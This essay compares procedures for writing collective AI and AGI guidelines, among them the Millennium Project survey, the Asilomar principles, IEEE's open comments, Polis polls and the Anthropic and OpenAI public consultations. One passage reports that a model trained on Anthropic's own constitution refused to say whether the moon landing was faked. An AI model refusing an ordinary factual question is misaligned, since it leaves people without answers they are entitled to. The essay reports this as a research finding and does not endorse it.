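Only 29% of the panel gave a 9 or 10 to continuous auditing by software embedded in every AGI, though the other 71% did not necessarily oppose it. One participant thought such auditing reasonable and compared it to the governor that keeps an engine from running out of control. Another wanted it to be voluntary, since bad actors would evade it, and a third thought real-time monitoring would be very hard to introduce in democracies. Under the recommendations, developers should nevertheless connect their AGI to national governance systems through embedded software for continuous real-time auditing.

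The organisers also kept two other low-rated proposals: that a UN agency learn from how arms-control treaties verify compliance (28%), and that developers give an AGI a "rich self-reflective and compassionate capability" (29%). They left out a more popular proposal for an independent system, modelled on the UN's climate panel, to monitor compliance (38%). The most surprising omission is a plain requirement for an off-switch that people can use, although 70% of the panel had given such a switch a top score. The organisers did recommend that an AGI must not operate its own power switch without a set procedure, and that built-in software should pause it after unexpected behaviour.

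The organisers could have used a simple rule, such as keeping each requirement that at least half the panel rated 9 or 10. 22 of the 41 requirements would have passed. With a threshold of 70%, only the top four would have passed, and with 90%, none.

Good arguments did not reliably affect the result either. About 60% of the panel gave top scores to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, fictional rules that robots must not harm people, must obey them and must protect themselves. One participant objected that the laws are a plot device and that Asimov repeatedly made fun of their contradictions, but the recommendation to respect them stayed in. The recommendation to audit an AGI's training material, which may run to trillions of words and word fragments, also stayed in, although several participants thought it impractical.

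The organisers revised the wording of some proposals after the panel had rated them. For example, the panel rated a proposal to embed UN governance software in all AGIs, and the organisers changed it to a recommendation that the UN "consider" developing such software for certified AGIs. The new version is more cautious and probably better, but nobody on the panel scored it.

The organisers did introduce the list as potential rules that "should be considered", and a list of ideas needs no strict threshold. But they also titled it a summary of recommendations, and they soon used the study to make firmer demands. In the Millennium Project's *Briefing Sheet on Governing AGI* (June 2024), the first item on the list of what is needed is a law to authorise a national licensing system for AGI. In the survey, 39% of respondents had given national licensing a 9 or 10.

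### Asilomar's 90% threshold

The Future of Life Institute, which held the January 2017 conference behind the Asilomar AI Principles, stated a decision rule. The institute works on extreme risks from technology and later helped pay for Phase 1 of the Millennium Project's study. Attendance was by invitation, as is usual for the institute's conferences, according to its *Asilomar AI Principles*.

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the conference organisers compiled a long list of views on managing AI from existing reports on its opportunities and dangers. They merged overlapping ideas into a set of principles, surveyed the attendees before the conference, and revised the set heavily. At the conference, small groups discussed the principles, improved some, added new ones and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same principle.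 The organisers then surveyed all the attendees about every version. The final list had 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of participants.

This procedure is much clearer than the Millennium Project's, because it excluded any principle without broad support. However, the institute's account gives neither tallies for individual principles nor the rejected versions, so outsiders cannot check how the vote shaped the wording. The institute's website hosted a moderated public discussion of the principles, but only after the attendees had settled the text. By the institute's count, 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other people have signed the principles.

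A high approval threshold encourages drafters to remove whatever a small minority dislikes. Suppose 100 people vote on a principle that laboratories should delay a release when outside testers find a serious fault. If 11 of them vote against it because it gives outsiders too much influence, the principle fails. The drafters can save it by saying instead that laboratories should take outside findings seriously, which all 100 can accept, including those who never intend to delay a release.

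The Asilomar principle on race avoidance looks like a text of this kind. It is that teams should cooperate actively to avoid cutting corners on safety standards, but it does not specify which standards, or what a team should do if a rival refuses. Another principle is that, without a consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. Two computer scientists supported it for opposite reasons, and their agreement on the wording hid a disagreement about what to work on. Roman Yampolskiy concluded that safety researchers should assume AI will become maximally capable and prepare for that. Dan Weld was bothered that the principle seemed to hint that superhuman AI was an immediate danger, which Weld thought a distraction from problems such as job losses.

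Under the first principle, research should aim to create "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". *Ethical Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2017), a post on the legal blog e-Discovery Team, criticises the phrasing and points out that the principle doesn't specify who should benefit, whereas IEEE's equivalent specifies human benefit. The post guesses that the drafters wanted to include all life on Earth. If so, writing that explicitly might have led some attendees to vote against the principle.

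The Millennium Project's survey suggests that precise rules can meet a high threshold. Its most popular requirements were fairly concrete, and the vague hope for a compassionate AGI was among the least popular. One participant rated a whole group of rules higher because they were very clear. People will support a specific rule if few of them object to what it requires. Drafters are most tempted to be vague where people disagree, which is also where developers most need guidance.

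Principles that carry the Asilomar name have been adopted by different procedures. In April 2026, another conference at the same site produced *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (2026). More than 100 experts deliberated, but the conference's secretariat adopted the principles. A secretariat can write a sharper text than 90% of participants would accept, but readers then cannot tell from the text how many of the experts agree with it.

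### IEEE's drafts and open comments

IEEE used a third method for *Ethically Aligned Design*. Its committees wrote a draft, invited anyone to comment, and then revised it. For the second version, IEEE posted every comment unchanged except for font and spacing. This was more transparent than the other two projects, because the Millennium Project's staff condensed participants' comments and the Asilomar organisers' account leaves out the losing versions. But IEEE published the comments while its committees were still reviewing them, so the collection does not show which ones changed the text.

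The comments had no fixed weight, and it is hard to see how they could have. Of the 73 submissions listed in the collection, 16 came from groups of engineering students at the University of Virginia. If the committees had counted each submission as a vote, one university would have had more than a fifth of the votes.

Some commenters also disagreed about oversight. Ross Nippoldt, a software test engineer, argued that self-regulation had failed in banking, car manufacturing and many other industries, and asked IEEE to recommend unbiased third-party checks. Karen Rivoire, who had worked in marketing and personnel, wrote that governance should empower every individual and that more watchdogs were not needed. No wording could fully satisfy both, so a committee had to choose between them or write something general about oversight.

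Open comments tend to make a text longer. Emil Vlad, an engineer, sent 18 numbered comments on the second version of *Ethically Aligned Design*. Eleven asked IEEE to add something, such as a mention of physical security or a way for users to override a system by hand, and only one suggested removing a passage (or rephrasing it). Most such requests are reasonable on their own. A committee can easily add a sentence on physical security, but deleting one may offend someone. These additions accumulate over several drafts, which may partly explain why the document grew so much between 2016 and 2019.

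Even people who want a short document usually have something to add to it. Rivoire wrote that a single page of questions would change behaviour more effectively than a full report, but then asked in the same submission where the parts on the ethics of classification and of imagery were.

IEEE did make one large cut, dropping the AGI chapter and two others, but it said it did so because of timing. No decision rule had led to such a cut.

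The medical survey by Quirke and colleagues had a more useful rule than any of these projects. An outcome qualified if at least 70% of all participants scored it 7 or more out of 9 and fewer than 15% scored it 3 or less. The survey rejected an outcome if at most half of each group (parents, health workers and researchers) gave it a high score. The remaining outcomes were kept for further discussion, and representatives of all three groups voted on the final set at online meetings.

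Under a rule like that, opposition counts as well as support. The 36% who gave the international chip centres a low rating would have counted against the plan, whereas the Millennium Project's ranking did not take them into account. Quirke and colleagues also let an outcome qualify if more than 70% of the parents alone gave it a high score, because the parents' children had lived with the condition. Anyone who used the rule for AGI guidelines would have to decide whose votes should be enough on their own.

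## Who takes part, who decides, and what difference it makes

Many people can share in the input, drafting, decision or enforcement of a guideline without sharing in the rest. If 10,000 people tell a laboratory how it should test an AGI, five employees turn their views into a text, and the laboratory's board approves it, only the input is widely shared. Five professors could also write a guideline by themselves, and the editors of 300 journals could enforce it by refusing papers from researchers who ignore it. The professors' guideline would probably change more experiments than the laboratory's, even though only its enforcement is widely shared.

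Input is the easiest of the four to spread. Organisers often use Polis, a free online tool in which people vote on short statements.

### How Polis groups voters

Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They cannot reply to a statement, but they can add a new one of up to 140 characters. The organisers usually write the first statements, known as seeds, and can reject later ones.

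Polis also sorts voters into opinion groups. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) examined 119 Polis conversations and the program's source code. The program builds a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It reduces the columns to two dimensions by principal component analysis, which puts people who voted alike close together on a map. It then divides the map by k-means clustering, which picks a centre for each group, assigns everyone to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its members, and repeats the last two steps. It also chooses how many groups to report, and smooths that choice so that the number doesn't jump about as votes arrive.

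When an organiser announces that the public falls into two camps, that result is partly due to the software. The program sorts people into two to five groups, so it divides even people who agree on almost everything. It produced exactly two groups in 85 of the 114 conversations for which the number was recorded. The number of groups also depends on the order in which votes arrived, because each calculation starts from the previous one. When Gelauff recalculated it from the final votes alone, the new number matched the reported one in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and lower in nine. Gelauff doesn't claim that the new numbers are more correct.

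Polis also picks which statement each person sees next. Under its normal rule, a statement that all of its first ten voters supported has 121 times the weight of one that all ten opposed, other things being equal. An unpopular idea can therefore drop out of sight before most participants have had a chance to consider it. (A bug switched this rule off from March 2025 to July 2026.)

### A research community polls itself

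In June 2025, Dudy, Simson and Long used Polis to study their own field. They asked people connected with FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, what the conference was and what it should become (*Taking Stock at FAccT*, 2026). Six people at a workshop, working in pairs, wrote 33 seed statements. The organisers then opened the poll to the conference's mailing list and Slack channel for about a month. They rejected no statements while the poll ran and removed two unusable ones afterwards.

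The poll drew 128 people, equal to about 6.5% of the Slack channel's 1,966 members, and they cast 4,531 votes. More than half of the participants joined after the final reminder. The six people at the workshop had written more than half of the 59 usable statements the poll ended with. Early statements received more votes, mainly because only nine participants came back later to look at new ones.

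The voters agreed more on goals than on how to reach them. They wanted an open, welcoming and affordable conference, but they were divided over free registration for students and limits on industry money. Local meetings for people who could not get a visa were an exception, with 71% in favor, 29% passing and nobody opposed.

At a town hall meeting during the same conference, someone who raised concerns about corporate funding had received a standing ovation, but the anonymous online poll found that opinions were divided. This is good evidence that a structured process can correct the impression a meeting leaves, although the people who voted were not necessarily the ones who applauded.

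The organisers summarised the results in a report for the conference's leaders. Dudy and colleagues acknowledge that participants did not revise the report and had no authority over what happened next. One participant wrote that voting for judgements is easy, but putting together a conference that satisfies all of them is harder.

*Participatory Governance for AGI Societal Impact* presents the same poll as a case study for governing the effects of AGI and describes it as deliberative polling, though it fits that description only loosely. *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains that in the deliberative polls developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. The FAccT voters were volunteers who read very short statements, and the topics they voted on included poster sessions,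 vegetarian food and plastic waste. Their votes don't show whether they could have agreed on when a laboratory should stop training a dangerous system.

### The Montreal Declaration

The Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence grew out of discussion workshops. The Université de Montréal presented a draft with seven principles in November 2017. During 2018, more than 500 citizens, experts and representatives of interested organisations discussed it. Many worked through imagined cases set a few years in the future, such as the use of AI in a hospital or a court. A team led by academics then rewrote the text.

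The final version, from December 2018, had ten principles, including new ones on solidarity, prudence and sustainable development. The text therefore changed a good deal during the consultation, but comparing the two versions cannot show which changes came from the public and which from the academics.

IEEE's contributors commented on a draft, but discussing cases can draw out opinions that this would miss. Someone with no opinion on the wording of a principle about autonomy may have a firm one about whether a hospital's program should overrule a patient. The organisers then have to work out which general principle that opinion supports, and they may reasonably disagree. The Declaration also concerns AI in general, and nobody has to sign it.

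### Public input into company texts

Two AI companies have asked about a thousand people each to help with texts that guide their models.

Anthropic trains its model Claude partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that the model uses to judge its own answers. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried writing one with the public. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults, representative of the country by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never heard of generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor answers.

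The researchers wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add their own, and they contributed 1,127. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and statements they considered irrelevant, which left 275. For example, they excluded "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything. Whether an AI should do so has since become a practical question, because some AI agents can send emails.

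Polis divided the voters into one group of 708 and another of 386. (That is 92 more people than the researchers recruited, perhaps because Polis can count someone twice who clears their browser's cookies.) The researchers then gave each statement a score for "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the estimated shares of each group that agree with it:

consensus score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

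Suppose 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one support a statement. About 83% of all voters support it, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would enter the constitution, although overall support for the two is nearly the same.

The researchers chose 0.723 to give the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, and not for being an especially fair level of support. They wanted the numbers to match so that training would go smoothly.

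*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this procedure a kind of majority rule. The formula protects a minority that forms its own group on the Polis map, but not smaller minorities. If 5% of each group firmly oppose a statement and everyone else supports it, the statement scores 0.90 and passes easily, even if those 5% are the people it would harm.

The researchers calculated that the public constitution shared about half its concepts with Anthropic's own. The public put more weight on objectivity and impartiality, and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. More than half of the public's principles encouraged good behaviour, whereas Anthropic's had focused on discouraging bad behaviour. The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights from this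 research.

OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In 2025 the company consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries, according to its *Collective alignment* (2025). Each participant saw five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices, without reading the Spec. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

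OpenAI tried two methods of turning these gaps into proposals. In one, an AI model looked for patterns of disagreement, proposed changes and tested whether they brought the Spec closer to people's rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. However, a researcher cannot read hundreds of thousands of responses.

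Internal reviewers at OpenAI made the final decisions, adopting some changes, postponing others and rejecting the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidance on political content but held back proposals on tailored political content and erotica. The reviewers had to consider dangers that did not come up when participants judged one answer at a time. A single persuasive message to a voter may look harmless, but a system that writes millions of them could manipulate an election. The company also admitted that it never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant.

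Both texts guide how a finished model should behave when somebody asks it about politics or self-harm. Neither is a guideline for AGI research, because neither covers whether a laboratory should build a more powerful model, how it should test one, or when it should stop. *Recursive Public*, a project inspired by a Taiwanese programme of online consultation, came closer to these questions. It used Polis to ask roughly 1,000 people what their priorities were in governing AI and how they might make decisions together.

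### A constitution with tokens and councils

Smitsman and colleagues want more people to share in making decisions as well as give input. Their 2024 framework for an AGI constitution proposes a Global AGI Governance Council to oversee the development of AGI and a Global AGI Ethics Council to advise that council on risks and human rights. The Governance Council would include experts, representatives of different wisdom traditions and people who speak for ecosystems. The framework requires a "transparent democratic process" to form it, but doesn't specify who would vote, how many members there would be or how long they would serve.

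Other participants would vote with digital tokens on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. If each token counted as one vote, anyone rich enough to buy most of the tokens could control the outcome. The proposal therefore includes quadratic voting, limits on how many tokens anyone can use, and reputation scores.

Under quadratic voting, *n* votes on a proposal cost *n*² tokens, so one vote costs one token, two cost four, and ten cost 100. Because each extra vote costs more than the last, people have a reason to save their tokens for the proposals that matter most to them. Quadratic voting also reduces the influence of wealth. Someone with 100 tokens can cast only ten votes on a proposal, which ten people with one token each can match. If each token bought one vote, the wealthy voter would win by 100 to ten.

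But suppose the rich voter opens 100 accounts and puts one token in each. Each account can buy one vote, so the 100 tokens buy 100 votes. Even four accounts of 25 tokens each would give the voter five votes per account, or 20 in total, twice as many as with one account. In general, someone who divides *T* tokens equally among *k* accounts gets √(*kT*) votes. A limit on tokens per account has the same weakness.

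For this reason the framework needs its identity protocol. Participants would have to prove their identity with verified digital credentials and checks like those banks run on new customers. In an emergency, several officials acting together could withdraw someone's verified status. The protocol is meant to collect as little private information as possible, but a worldwide vote would still require checking the identities of people who have no passport or have good reason to hide from their government. Identity checks also can't stop a rich voter from paying 99 real people to vote as instructed.

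The protocol would also cover AI systems that take part in governance. If they could vote, organisers would have to decide whether a thousand copies of one program count as a thousand voters.

People would earn reputation scores for contributions, ethical actions and alignment with the constitution's principles, and these scores could affect their voting power. A person who thinks one of the principles is wrong might therefore have less say in a vote on whether to change it. The proposal allows appeals, and its scores are meant to reward long-term engagement, which would make the system harder to game with a short burst of activity. It doesn't settle how far reputation should affect anyone's power.

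In an emergency, the Governance Council could intervene directly, but the framework's two descriptions of this power differ slightly. Article 6 lets the council act on a "clear and imminent threat" to public safety or critical infrastructure, or when an AGI intentionally violates human rights. Article 9 makes intervention a last resort for cases where an AGI's behaviour causes severe harm and violates the constitution. If an AGI had prepared to shut down a power grid but had not yet done so, the council could act under Article 6, but a strict reading of Article 9 would require it to wait until the shutdown caused severe harm.

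Several people would have to authorise an intervention with separate digital keys. If the council required nine out of ten keyholders, the power would be hard to abuse, but two absent or stubborn members could block an urgent shutdown. Requiring only two would let a pair of members seize control. The framework gives no number, and it lists the danger of abuse among the questions for others to discuss.

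Smart contracts, programs that run automatically when certain conditions are met, would send an alert if a developer broke the rules, and could also handle votes and reputation. But a smart contract cannot switch off a laboratory computer that was never connected to the network. The framework relies on the United Nations and international courts for binding rules, so enforcement would largely remain with governments.

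Smitsman and colleagues consulted far fewer people than they would like to involve in the eventual constitution. They thank 14 people for their input, including Jerome Glenn of The Millennium Project, and they invited experts to comment on an earlier version. The first seven articles follow a template that Smitsman had already designed. The money came from the SingularityNET Foundation and the AQAL Foundation, which are connected with two of the four authors, Goertzel and Mariana Bozesan. This is normal for a discussion paper, but it means that a small group chose the vision, the values and the voting methods that the wider public would start from.

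No government or AI company appears to have adopted the framework. It is meant as a guide to writing a constitution, so strictly speaking there is nothing to adopt yet. Goertzel and Smitsman developed it into a draft set of principles for discussion at a 2024 conference on beneficial AGI.

The table compares the actual projects with what the constitution's authors propose for the future.

| Project | Input | Drafting | Decision | Enforcement |
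|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT poll | 128 volunteers | Participants wrote statements; researchers wrote the report | Conference leaders | None beyond the leaders' own choices |
| Montreal Declaration | More than 500 people | A team led by academics | The same team | None; people sign voluntarily |
| Anthropic's public constitution | 1,002 American adults | Participants; researchers edited | Votes, with a cut-off set by researchers | Anthropic, by training a test model |
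| OpenAI's Model Spec | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI staff, with help from AI models | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| AGI constitution, 2024 framework | 14 named advisers and invited comments | Four authors | Four authors | None |
| AGI constitution, as proposed | Anyone with a stake in AGI | Open | Token holders and councils | Councils, smart contracts and courts |

### Experts or the public

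The case for collective guidelines also assumes that many people can write a better-founded or more acceptable text than a small group can. In academic work up to 2019, some technical writers argued for government by experts and some philosophers for democratic control.

Some of the technical authors argued that people cannot properly judge a principle until they have seen many examples of it in practice, and nobody had seen an AGI. They also worried that politicians would respond to public fear with short-sighted rules. But they did not all want power in a few hands. Some wanted funders to support many research groups with different approaches rather than one huge programme like the Manhattan Project. Goertzel, writing with Gabriel Axel Montes in 2019, favoured decentralised democratic governance with a limited amount of "high-level benevolent stewardship".

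The philosophers doubted that anyone was an expert on a machine that did not exist. Specialists disagreed widely about when AGI would arrive and could not test their predictions, so their judgement might be little better than anyone else's. This argument is somewhat weaker now that researchers can experiment on systems such as GPT-6 Astra. The philosophers' argument about self-interest has held up better. The people who build a technology often gain more from it than others do, and technical skill does not make them more willing to share those gains.

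*Experimental Publics* connects the modern dispute with an older one between the American writers Walter Lippmann and John Dewey. Dewey thought experts should reveal the facts that policies depend on, but not make the policies. Applied to AGI, this suggests that engineers can estimate how often an off-switch will fail, but their training doesn't qualify them to judge whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure is acceptable to the people who would suffer the consequences. This argument answers the technical authors' complaint about public ignorance better than claiming that the public knows as much as they do.

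One of the two main arguments for involving the public is about legitimacy. *The Right to AI* (2025) asserts that people should have a meaningful part in developing and governing the AI systems that shape their lives. On this view, even an excellent guideline is flawed if the people it affects had no say in it. Huang and colleagues add that people who disagree about principles may still accept the outcome of a fair procedure.

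The other argument is that people who suffer a particular harm are often the first to notice it. A laboratory with no blind employees may not realise that its safety warnings don't work with screen readers. The public's emphasis on accessibility in Anthropic's experiment fits this argument.

These arguments imply different choices of participants. To gather information, organisers should look for people with unusual knowledge, and 20 may be enough. To make a text legitimate, they need people who can fairly represent everyone affected, even if many of these representatives have nothing new to say.

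### What the comparison with a small group shows

Anthropic's experiment is the closest thing to a direct test. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on the company's own, keeping everything else the same. The two did equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and people who chatted with both found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability.

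It also answered some factual questions that the other model avoided. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

Unexpectedly, the model trained on principles written by a representative sample of Americans was slightly worse at reflecting Americans' political opinions, by two or three percentage points across the spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public had asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to give an opinion.

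In at least one case, a thousand people with no special training produced a text that worked about as well as a company's own, and better in one respect, which is encouraging for collectively written guidelines. But the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. They also did not resolve what a model should do when two principles conflict, or test whether Americans accepted the public text more readily than Anthropic's. And while people can notice a bad chatbot principle by talking to the chatbot, a bad rule for AGI research might go unnoticed until a rare accident.

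A little evidence on acceptability comes from elsewhere. In a 2024 randomised trial by Venkat, described by Gelauff, a nationally representative sample saw summaries of opinion produced by different methods. People felt better represented by a summary from a method based on social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, than by the one from Polis. The way organisers summarise opinions can therefore lose them some acceptance, even when they collect the same kind of opinions.

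### Who turns up

Open invitations attract people with time, interest and strong feelings. The FAccT organisers could not tell how well their 128 voters represented the community, and since the poll was anonymous, some people could have voted twice from different devices.

Organisers can make participants much harder to dismiss as enthusiasts by choosing them at random or matching a sample to the population, as Anthropic did. Deliberation can also address participants' lack of knowledge. According to *DeliberationBench*, studies of deliberative polls have found that participants learn measurably and that average opinions often change substantially. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes two deliberative forums on AI chatbots and agents that brought together 1,500 people from six countries. These methods are slow and expensive.

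AGI, though, would affect everyone, so the relevant population is the whole world. Anthropic consulted only Americans and excluded those who knew nothing about generative AI, and OpenAI's participants had to read English. Many people would have been ineligible for both projects. A random sample of the world's population is possible in principle, but nobody running these projects has tried one, and a thousand English readers are not enough to justify presenting a guideline as the view of humanity.

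### Who sets the questions

In Gelauff's data, the typical organiser wrote 23 statements before opening a conversation. Across 112 conversations, participants submitted 37,366 statements and organisers rejected about 45% of them. Polis doesn't notify participants when an organiser rejects their statement. OpenAI kept even tighter control, because its staff chose all the prompts. In a follow-up study with the same prompts, OpenAI let participants write their own criteria for a good answer, but participants could see only their own criteria, so they couldn't support anyone else's.

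Organisers can't avoid having some control over the statements people vote on. In Anthropic's early trials without seed statements, people were confused about what to propose, and an organiser who accepted everything would have to publish spam and insults. The statements organisers write don't necessarily make them look good, either. In Gelauff's data, 29% of votes on the opening seeds were disagreements, compared with 17% of votes on participants' own statements. This may be because opening seeds are more provocative, which can be useful.

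The organisers of a consultation on AGI research might ask how laboratories should test their systems and reject the statement "Laboratories should not build AGI at all" as irrelevant. The vote would then not show how many participants held that view, however many people took part. A sensible remedy is to let participants propose questions before the vote and to publish every rejected statement with the reason for rejecting it. Readers could then see whether the organisers had removed a duplicate or an inconvenient idea.

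### Consultation without power

van Geuns (2025), in *Beyond the Facade*, calls participation in AI governance a "grand performance" that leaves the real machinery untouched. Critics often use Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation", a 1969 scale that runs from manipulating citizens at the bottom, through consulting them, to citizens having control at the top. Most of the projects here stand somewhere in the middle. OpenAI's participants could influence the Model Spec, but they could not make the company change a word.

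Consultation can still matter if somebody with power has a reason to listen. In 2015 Taiwan used Polis in a dispute between Uber and taxi drivers. Dudy and colleagues recount that people on both sides agreed on some statements, such as one saying that private passenger vehicles should be registered, and that the government wrote new regulations informed by this agreement. The participants had no formal power, but the government needed to settle the dispute and could make its solution binding. No comparable body is ready to act on the results of a worldwide poll on AGI research.

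Giving participants a binding vote is not always the better choice. OpenAI had a fair reason to hold back permissive rules on political content if those rules could enable large-scale manipulation, and people who had judged only single answers were poorly placed to settle that by vote. But the company also has a commercial interest in the limits it sets on its own product. An independent panel could hear the safety argument and decide instead.

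Organisers who want to keep the final say can still commit, before the consultation begins, to answering proposals publicly. A laboratory could promise to publish a reply to every proposal that passes a stated level of support, and to explain any refusal within 90 days. It could then no longer ignore such a proposal without people noticing. Similarly, Dudy and colleagues want FAccT's leaders to give a visible response in the conference's next round.

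## How the frameworks are meant to change public discussion, and whether they do

Organisers who cannot force a laboratory to follow their guidelines can still try to change how people talk about AGI. But "shaping discussion" can refer to quite different effects, and each needs its own evidence.

| Effect | What would show it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| More attention | Coverage, searches or speeches rise above the level expected without the text | A rise in the month of publication |
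| Different framing | Journalists or politicians who used to ask one question start asking another | The authors ask the new question |
| Shared terms | People who had no part in the drafting use its definitions or phrases | The authors repeat them |
| New speakers | People who had stayed out of the debate join it and keep contributing | A long list of signatories |
| A place on an official agenda | A parliament, ministry or UN body schedules the subject because of the text | An official receives a copy |

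Suppose a group publishes a guideline on testing AGI in May, and newspapers print 600 articles about AGI that month, up from 400 in April. If a company released a much-discussed model in the same month, the extra 200 articles may have nothing to do with the guideline. A researcher could count how many of the 600 mention the guideline or borrow its wording. If only 15 do, its direct effect on coverage was small, though an editor who read it might have commissioned a few of the others. A stronger test would compare people who had read the guideline with similar people who had not.

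### What the organisers hope for

David Wood, who wanted better arguments about AI, complained in the Transpolitica survey that most public discussion of it had four faults. People concentrated on the AI of the day and neglected AGI. They often considered only one side of the subject, such as the technical one, and left out politics, incentives and compliance. They either dismissed the problems or decided that everyone was doomed. They went over familiar topics and avoided the questions that most needed attention. Wood thought academics and think tanks had the same faults as people on social media.

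Wood published selected comments rather than poll results, and encouraged participants to post their answers on their own blogs with a link back. An opinion poll would have had these same faults, since it counts whatever opinions people already hold. Wood also hoped that anyone who thought hard about one question might notice a serious flaw in their own view of AGI.

The published comments only partly avoid the faults. Jose Cordeiro foresaw "a world of abundance thanks to AGI", and Dirk Bruere thought people could only react to the effects of AGI, not plan for them. Others were more careful. A participant named Neil argued that a halt would make catastrophe more likely, because people who release AI in small, tested steps discover its dangers while the risks are still low. Jenina Bas pointed out that an AGI might need people to carry out its decisions, and that many people doing banal tasks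 could together cause widespread harm. So the survey drew out some of the arguments Wood wanted, at least from the people who took part.

The coalition behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) wanted public backing for positions it had already settled on. The declaration's 33 principles include a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe, off-switches for powerful systems, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. According to *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), the coalition wrote the text at several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, called it a "North Star" for a growing movement. By early December 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed.

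King Charles III had a less definite aim. In September 2026 he met leading figures from the AI industry, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, at Dumfries House in Scotland. Beforehand, a royal official said that the King would offer no views and wanted to "convene, engage, listen and encourage debate", according to The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit*. Participants from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies then helped develop ten principles, which the King launched at Buckingham Palace on December 4.

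The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions of international affairs, ran the talks that followed the September meeting. In *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the foundation says it wants to give people values and limits by which to judge their choices, not to prescribe a regulatory system. At the launch, the King hoped the principles would help "sustain a wider conversation" and encourage people to put them into practice, LBC reports in *King warns 'little time to lose' to protect humanity from AI threats*.

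Most of the ten principles are broad, such as that prudence at the frontier is common sense and that people should share AI's benefits and burdens fairly. But Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) reports that the text also contains a passage on absolute limits for biological weapons, AI systems that copy themselves, and attacks on critical systems. These limits will require international agreement, according to the article, so the text does point towards rules of some kind.

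Confidential talks are an odd way to start a public conversation, because outsiders cannot learn from arguments they never see. The King had heard that the participants sometimes disagreed, but someone who reads that prudence is common sense cannot tell whether a company wanted stronger wording, or what the others replied. Readers of Wood's survey, by contrast, can find out why Neil opposes a halt. Defenders of private meetings answer that people speak more frankly without an audience. That may well produce a better text, but it does little to help the public understand it.

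### Polls taken before the declaration

The campaign for the Pro-Human declaration has published figures on public opinion. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports a survey of 1,004 likely voters in the United States, who chose between opposing statements on February 19 and 20. Eighty percent preferred humans in charge, with strong oversight and limits, while 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated AI and the rest were unsure. Sixty-nine percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until someone proves it safe.

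These answers cannot show that the declaration changed anyone's mind, because the institute collected them about two weeks before the declaration came out on March 4. They suggest that the coalition had written down what most voters already thought. Existing agreement helps a campaign put pressure on politicians, but it leaves fewer people to persuade. The main question also combined two issues, so a voter who wanted humans in charge but few regulations had no suitable answer.

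The institute's advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, offers a better opportunity to measure an effect. It will cost up to $8 million and was live in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina when the declaration came out. Researchers could compare how opinion changed in those states with how it changed in similar states without the advertisements. A larger change in the five states would be fair evidence that the advertisements worked, but not that the 33 principles did, since many viewers will never read them.

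### Framing the debate

The King's principles are too new for anyone to have measured their effect, but the first reports show how little control organisers have over framing. The first of the ten principles is that AI is an essential engine of human progress, but ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) said in its headline that the principles were meant to head off "existential risks", and LBC led with the King's warning that the world had little time to lose. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) kept the Ditchley Foundation's own phrase, "human-centred".

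Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI researcher Stuart Russell also drew opposite lessons from the launch. Hassabis valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about values and international cooperation. Russell welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies could no longer decide alone what happens, and that governments should listen to the companies' own warnings. The Ditchley Foundation had tried to avoid regulation, but the launch gave Russell an audience for an argument about government.

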